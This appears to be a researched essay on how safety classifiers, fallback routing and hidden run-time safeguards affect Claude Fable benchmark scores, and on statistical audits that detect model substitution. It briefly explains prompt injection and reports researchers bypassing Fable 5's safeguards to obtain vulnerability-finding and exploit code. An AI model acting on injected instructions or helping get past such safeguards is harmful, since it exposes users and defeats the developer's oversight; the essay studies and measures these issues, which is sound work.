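GPT-5.5's results provide a check, because Anthropic's classifiers did not affect them. If 15% of tasks were diverted, GPT-5.5's two pass rates imply that it solved about 25% of them, slightly above its rate on the untouched tasks. The diverted tasks therefore don't seem to have been harder in general. If Fable 5 had stayed one point behind GPT-5.5 on them, as it did on the untouched tasks, it would have solved about 24% instead of 17.6%. By this estimate, the classifiers lowered its pass rate by about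 6 points on the diverted tasks and one point overall. The estimate is rough because models have different strengths.

These results also bear on whether handovers hurt performance. The interrupted runs passed 17.6% of their tasks, while Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of the untouched ones. If the two groups of tasks are about equally hard for Opus 4.8, taking over partway did not lower its pass rate. This is only weak evidence that the handover did not cause the points lost on Terminal-Bench, because the tasks and time limits were different there.

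### The September pair

The next versions were also the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The software company Vellum notes that Mythos 5.1 appears in only one row of the launch table, for Terminal-Bench 4.0. That version of the benchmark has 66 tasks and emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips.

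| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a footnote to the table in which Anthropic attributes the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". If Anthropic ran the test with older classifiers than the ones it released, the 5.1-point gap may overstate how much performance customers lose.

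Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. paddo concludes that the gap is real because it is much larger than two points, but the relevant figure is the standard error of the difference. With two points for each model and no pairing, that is:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

The gap is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. The standard formula, assuming all the trials are independent, gives errors that match the published ones but are more exact, at 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1 and 1.6 for Fable 5.1. With these, the gap is 2.1 standard errors.

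However, ten or fifteen attempts at one task are not independent. If Anthropic did use that formula, it probably overstated the noise on these 66 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. It would also have understated the uncertainty about other tasks. A gap of 5.1 points equals about three and a half tasks, and a different set of 66 could easily include more or fewer that trigger the classifiers.

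The footnote is better evidence than the significance test, because Anthropic could see which trials its classifiers had interrupted. The safeguards very probably lowered the score on these tasks, but it is far less certain how much they would lower performance on a company's own command-line work.

The September card also gives rounded Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for the older pair, 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5. On the public leaderboard, which used five trials per task, Fable 5 scored 44.5%. Noise between two runs of Fable 5 can therefore be almost as large as the measured drop in score from its classifiers.

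paddo also argues that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity, so the whole loss falls on work that the safeguards were never meant to affect. That goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's list of subjects describes the test's emphasis, not all 66 tasks, and the published results don't identify the tasks that triggered the classifiers. They could have been unrelated work on graphics chips, or tasks that involve inspecting compiled programs, which would be much closer to the restricted domain.

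### When an intervention scores zero

The size of the September gap also depends on what happened after each flag. According to paddo, the flagged Terminal-Bench tasks went to Opus 4.8. The system card's account of the test omits the scoring rule and the share of trials affected.

A reader can't work out from the two scores alone how often the classifiers intervened. If Anthropic had scored interrupted trials as zero, a 5.1-point loss would mean that the classifiers stopped about 8% of typical trials. If Opus 4.8 had finished the interrupted trials and scored, say, 40% on them, the same loss would mean that the classifiers stopped about 24%.

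For two other tests, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench (automated office work), the card does specify the rule. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, as paddo reports. Fable 5.1's scores of 31.4% on AutomationBench and 41.7% on the strict version of OSWorld 2.0 are therefore lower limits on what the model can do without the safeguards. They also understate the performance users of Anthropic's own applications would get, because Opus would usually take over there when the safeguards intervened. They reflect the performance a developer would get using the API without fallback.

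On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored 17.4% in June, when Anthropic says its scores included fallback to Opus 4.8, and 17.1% in September, when tasks where the safeguards intervened scored zero. If the test did not change, the small difference suggests that Opus 4.8 contributed little to the June score and that the safeguards probably intervened on only a few tasks.

### Lower resistance to attacks

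When a weaker model takes over, users can lose resistance to prompt injection as well as accuracy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a code file. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against these attacks with its production safeguards on. In one coding test that paddo describes, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through a fallback model's response rather than one of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 wrote itself.

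This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks. The classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left the model with the easier ones. The diverted tasks on Agents' Last Exam create the same problem. A fair test would run Mythos 5.1 without classifiers against the same attacks.

In its tests for harmful conduct, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A safeguard can therefore make some answers less safe, although it still keeps the stronger model's abilities away from attackers.

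### Version 5.2

On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Scores for the two 5.2 models on the same test would measure how much the current classifiers lower performance. The June and September gaps are not a safe basis for estimating this, because two changes affect the gap in opposite directions. Switching to a weaker model lowers performance more when the main model is more capable, unless the fallback model has improved as well, but more precise classifiers would trigger fewer switches.

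### Which score belongs in the headline

When a model scores differently with and without classifiers, its developer has to choose which score to advertise. Anthropic's launch table in June put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one column. FindSkill's guide, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the starred rows in that table showed the unrestricted Mythos 5's results. The guide's version of the table gives 88.0% for Terminal-Bench 2.1 under both names, although Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

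The choice of which version's score to use can change how the model compares with its rivals. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's Codex. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher, but Fable 5 was ahead by less than a point, which is well within the noise. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 beat it by 3.5. A customer deciding whether to pay more for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 would have got less than half of the advantage that Mythos 5.1 showed.

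There is a good case for reporting what the weights can do. Researchers use benchmarks to track progress in AI and governments use them to judge risk, and a classifier setting would distort both. Vals AI's stricter GPQA score puts Fable 5 behind 93 models, which clearly doesn't mean that those models know more science. A score for the weights also stays valid until the weights change, whereas a score with classifiers goes out of date whenever the developer adjusts the classifiers. Mowshowitz takes this approach with the 5.2 models, referring to Mythos by default and to Fable only where the difference matters.

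*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues for the score customers get, because a result without classifiers describes a system the public can't use, and developers need to know how much of the model's ability they will receive. paddo agrees, and calls it honest of Anthropic to include the zeros in its September results.

Both sides are right about the score they want, because the two scores measure different things. But a product's headline figure should describe the product, so a table advertising Fable should lead with Fable's score and give the fallback rate and the treatment of refusals beside it. The Mythos score should appear separately as a measure of the underlying model. Anthropic's September row for Terminal-Bench comes close to this. It lacks only the fallback rate, which would let readers calculate how much each intervention lowered the score.

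Outside testers could now do some of this work. More organisations can apply to use Mythos through Anthropic's expanded access programmes, and an approved organisation could run Mythos and Fable on the same tasks with the same tools and machines. Tests would be most useful in clinical medicine, laboratory science and defensive security, where Anthropic has published few or no paired results.

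## Telling a changed model from a changed wrapper

Few people can run Mythos and Fable side by side. Most customers have access to only one product and suspect that it worked better last month. The developer may have changed the weights, tightened a classifier, rewritten the system prompt or introduced a server fault, and any of these can produce the same disappointing answer. A tester who saved earlier results for each question can narrow down the cause.

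### Splitting the results

The tester first records which model wrote each answer and any refusal category that came with it. Some products show this beside the answer, and others only in their logs. The tester then sorts the questions into those the classifiers flagged in either run and those they never flagged, and compares each group's score with its score in the earlier run.

A small test reported on the site seconds0 shows why the split matters. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model can't answer a third of an ordinary exam. The sample is too small to rule out occasional blocks in the subjects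 that had none, since the true rate could be as high as 18% even with zero blocks in 15 questions.

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 questions in June and again in July, and its score falls from 80% to 74%. The classifiers flagged nothing in June and 150 questions in July. The table shows two ways the 60 lost answers could be spread.

| Questions | Correct in June | Correct in July, pattern A | Correct in July, pattern B |
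|---|---|---|---|
| 150 flagged in July | 120 | 66 | 111 |
| 850 never flagged | 680 | 674 | 629 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 740 | 740 |

If the model's result changed on 10% of the unflagged questions, the standard error for that group is about 1.1 points. In pattern A, the unflagged group lost 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Nine-tenths of the lost answers are on flagged questions, so the wrapper is almost certainly responsible for most of the drop. In pattern B, the unflagged group lost 6 points, more than five standard errors, and the flagged group lost the same proportion. The flags explain little of that drop, so the company should suspect the weights or the servers.

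With pattern A, the company can also give the 150 flagged questions directly to the fallback model. If that model gets about 66 right, the switch to a weaker model explains the loss. If it gets 100 right, 34 of the lost answers must have another cause, such as a poor handover or refusals that no model retried.

### Losses without a flag

A drop in performance on unflagged questions doesn't prove that the weights changed, because some parts of the wrapper affect every request without leaving a flag.

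The system prompt is the easiest part of the wrapper to check. Through the API, testers can supply their own fixed prompt, so a performance loss that appears only in the chat application probably comes from the application's instructions or tools. Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model generates before its answer, can also change without the user noticing. Testers should set it explicitly where they can and compare how many tokens the model used in each run.

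A tester can check the harness and the grader by rerunning an open model from files saved at the time of the first test. Its weights can't have changed, so if its score has also fallen, the fault is in the test.

Serving faults are harder to identify. New weights normally affect everyone who uses that version of the model, whereas a fault may affect only some servers. Repeating the test at different hours and through different cloud companies can reveal an uneven drop in performance. An uneven drop doesn't prove there is a fault, because a developer may also introduce new weights gradually.

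Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes such a case. After users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the system drop the most likely next token.

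None of these bugs changed the weights or had anything to do with safety restrictions. Later requests from a misrouted user tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem. A bug in 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions on a 500-question test.

### When behaviour changes but ability may not

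A change in the weights can also alter a model's habits in a way that looks like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number on the test was prime. When they also tested composite numbers, the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, but both score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The test had measured each version's default answer, and neither version was very good at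 recognising primes.

The study's programming result had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The researchers did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

The study showed that the product had changed, but not that GPT-4 had lost the ability to do mathematics or write programs. The change still matters to a company whose software breaks when formatting marks appear. Similarly, a tester could mistake a safety-restricted model's new habit of hedging for missing knowledge. Before concluding that a change to the weights removed an ability, the tester should reword a sample of the failed questions, use equal numbers of questions for each possible answer, and read some of the replies.

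### Fable 5's return in July 2026

Fable 5 launched on June 9, and three days later the US government placed export controls on it. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

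Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Poireault (2026) repeated the warning in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on the day the model returned.

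Many users nevertheless concluded that the model itself had become less intelligent. According to paddo, a rerun of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A rerun can show that the points were lost on rerouted tasks, which is good evidence that the wrapper caused the drop. It can't prove that the weights are identical, though Anthropic's announcement mentions a new classifier and no new weights.

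Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares scores from before and after the suspension. Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark has integration tasks, which involve building software, and observability tasks, which involve debugging from the kind of data that running systems record. APEX-Agents tests professional-services work.

| Test | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 points |
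| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 points |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 points |

Nearly all the loss fell on debugging, as one would expect from Anthropic's warning. A change in the weights could have damaged only debugging, but that is much less likely. On APEX-Agents, the July model used about 6% fewer tokens per run. This might reflect a small change in settings or ordinary variation, but it did not noticeably affect the score.

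The size of the debugging loss is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on observability tasks, and the flagged tasks were typical, the share p that it took over would have to satisfy:

69.7 − p × (69.7 − 45.3) = 50.3

This gives p of about 79%. If the interrupted tasks had scored zero, flagging 28% of the tasks would have been enough. Mercor gives no fallback rate, so the classifier may have intervened on most of the debugging tasks, or on a moderate share of them if the handovers often failed or if it flagged the tasks where Fable 5 was furthest ahead.

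The dispute arose even though Anthropic had announced the cause in advance. Programmers couldn't tell from a general warning whether the classifier had affected a particular bad answer, especially if their tool recorded the switch only in its logs.

### Comparing two piles of answers

Outsiders often have no record of flags and no correct answers to grade against, but they can still test statistically whether two collections of text came from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the approach that most later work builds on.

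The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, several times each. A simple program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they match. The test combines three averages:

distance = similarity within pile 1 + similarity within pile 2 − 2 × similarity between the piles

If one model wrote both piles, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the first pile match at 12 positions on average, two from the second pile match at 14, and an answer from the first pile matches one from the second at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes the piles, splits the mixture at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance of 8 or more.

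In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. Watermarked models are given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text. The test also detected swaps between different models every time, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs. It was much worse at detecting small changes in numerical precision.

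After one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 programming examples, the test could detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. This matters for restrictions inside the weights because it shows that a narrow change to the weights can be detectable in text on unrelated subjects, though the model didn't necessarily become worse at those subjects.

Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The distance between two services' answers explained only 39% of the variation in how much their programming accuracy differed. Distance is therefore a poor substitute for an ability test, though a large distance is a reason to run one.

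For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference, so they need answers collected from the same service before the suspected change. But a new system prompt can produce a significant difference even with the same weights, so the test can't tell a changed model from a changed wrapper unless the tester controls the prompt and records any fallbacks.

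### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider may send only a fraction of requests to another model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed for this case. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the claimed model, then ranks the service's answer among them using the local model's probabilities. Every rank is equally likely if the models match, but the ranks tend to cluster in part of the range if the provider has substituted another model.

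Honest providers can also look suspicious because they use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. *API-TAIL* (2026) raised the detection thresholds of both earlier tests until they could pass a range of settings that honest providers might use. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that replaced 10% of the answers.

The method that *API-TAIL* proposes runs the claimed model on each returned answer and measures how surprising the text is. A token to which the model gave probability p has a surprise of −log p. The score for a whole answer is:

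z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The expected surprise and the standard deviation are those for text written by the claimed model itself. The tester first chooses the temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero, since an unusual temperature shifts every answer. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3, because a substitute model makes individual answers look strange, and compares that count with the highest threshold needed for any of the honest settings.

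The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. The chance of detecting a substitute depended heavily on how closely it resembled the claimed model. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with the settings an ordinary user would get.

| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 requests | 10% of 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
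| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 93% |
| The previous Qwen release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests helped in the third row but not in the fourth. A fallback from one Claude model to another could be similarly hard to detect from text alone, because models from one developer often write alike. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude.

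*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses both complete substitution and mixed routing, in which a reseller sends only some requests to another model. It builds a statistical fingerprint of each model from a set of short probes. The tester needs trusted access to each candidate model to identify the substitute.

Tracking output probabilities is a cheaper way to monitor one service over time. If an API returns each token's probability, a tester can repeat a short prompt every day and watch for a shift. If it returns only text, the tester has to estimate the probabilities from many one-word answers. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often a model gives a particular answer, with 80% power, the tester needs about 380 answers from each period. Such a shift is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt either.

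### Long conversations confuse the tests

Fallback often happens partway through a conversation, where these methods are least reliable. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers that let the advertised model answer the first four turns and then switch to a cheaper one. The replacement model imitated the style of the earlier turns. A classifier trained to recognise models from their writing identified Claude Haiku in 87% of its own conversations, but in only 54% of the conversations it took over from Claude Sonnet.

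Asking the model for its name doesn't help show whether the model or its wrapper has changed. DeepSeek's model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a suitable system prompt made every substitute model give the advertised model's name.

Long conversations also cause false alarms. When Tian asked a Gemma model for a random digit, it chose 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who had calibrated such questions on new conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma as a substitute every time, and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. With references from new conversations, the test from *Model Equality Testing* rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

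Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and ranks the suspicious reply among the answers. With four reference answers, a reply from the official model has a one in five chance of looking the least like the official model, so one such result is weak evidence. Four in a row would happen by chance 0.16% of the time. In tests on two closed models, the method wrongly flagged 5.6% of sessions that used the official model and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns.

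This comparison works against a reseller but not against rerouting by the developer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, they may also flag the copy that the tester sends to the official API. By default, the API then returns a refusal, so the tester has no reference answer. If the tester has turned on fallback, the answers may match because both came from Opus instead of Fable. The tester would need answers from before the change or access to the same model without the classifiers. If the service reports every fallback accurately, checking the reported model name is easier and more reliable than any of these tests.

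### The safeguard that changed the model as it ran

Fable 5 first shipped with a hidden safeguard on frontier AI development. The safeguard is hard to classify as part of either the model or the wrapper, because it could change how the model produced its answer.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original system card, which named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, so it is a change to the wrapper. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a developer can attach for selected requests without changing the original weights. With the last two methods, the stored model stays the same but performs a different calculation for some users.

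If there is no notice and the model name stays the same, a tester following the procedure above would put an affected question in the unflagged group and suspect a change in the weights or a server fault.

Run-time modification can also do more damage than its designers intend. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in Mythos 5. With the version that launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did unmodified. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned normally when a harmless request triggered the safeguard.

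Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A tester would need to send about 10,000 ordinary requests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If it reduced the score on every affected request from 80% to zero, the average score would fall by only 0.024 percentage points. But if each affected organisation sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered roughly 30% of their requests. Large AI companies probably send much more than average, so the share would be smaller, but the effect on one research team could still have been serious.

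thezvi argued that the secrecy would do more harm than the safeguard itself. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage, including the great majority whom the safeguard never touched. He thought that visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive. Many critics also doubted the 0.03% estimate, and they had no practical way to check it.

The software engineer Addy Osmani accepted that Anthropic might have to keep the mechanism secret to prevent attacks, but asked for a simple signal whenever the system handled a request differently. But thezvi pointed out that all AI companies inhibit some answers in ways users can't see, including through ordinary training. Training, however, gives everyone the same model, so an outsider can at least repeat a test on it.

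Anthropic announced the switch to a visible fallback within 48 hours. It warned that the visible version would produce more false positives for a time because it had to be harder to evade. The safeguard therefore probably disrupted more harmless requests after the change, but users could see when this happened and testers could measure it.

### What developers would have to disclose

To tell a changed model from a changed wrapper, outsiders need the service to report which model wrote each part of an answer, whether a classifier intervened and in which category, and whether anything modified the model as it ran. This report should come with each answer in every product, including other companies' applications.

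Developers would also have to publish a version number for the weights and separate ones for the system prompt, the classifiers, the fallback model and the default reasoning effort. Customers could then have seen that only the classifier changed in July, and again in August, when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. A public log of serving faults, with dates and the share of requests affected, would cover cases like the one in September 2025.

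The most useful addition to published benchmarks would be the result for each question, with a flag wherever the safeguards intervened. Developers could release these scores and flags while withholding the text of dangerous questions.

These disclosures would give attackers some information, since every notice of a block helps them work out what a classifier blocks. Version numbers reveal much less. A developer worried about detailed flags could give them only to vetted testers, along with access to the same weights without the classifiers.

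All of this still depends on the developer's honesty, because a version number doesn't prove which weights produced an answer. Cryptographic proofs could in principle prove that, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a very small image model. *DiFR* (2025) offers a more practical method for an auditor who can run the model. The provider and the auditor share the seed that determines the model's random choices, so the auditor can check one answer instead of comparing collections of answers. The method has to allow for tiny differences between computers, which prevent an exact match. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor access to the weights or let the auditor run the check on the developer's machines.

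Independent testers also need terms that let them use private questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic required prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days. Without an exception for such tests, the foundation would have no earlier score for comparison if users later said the model had changed.
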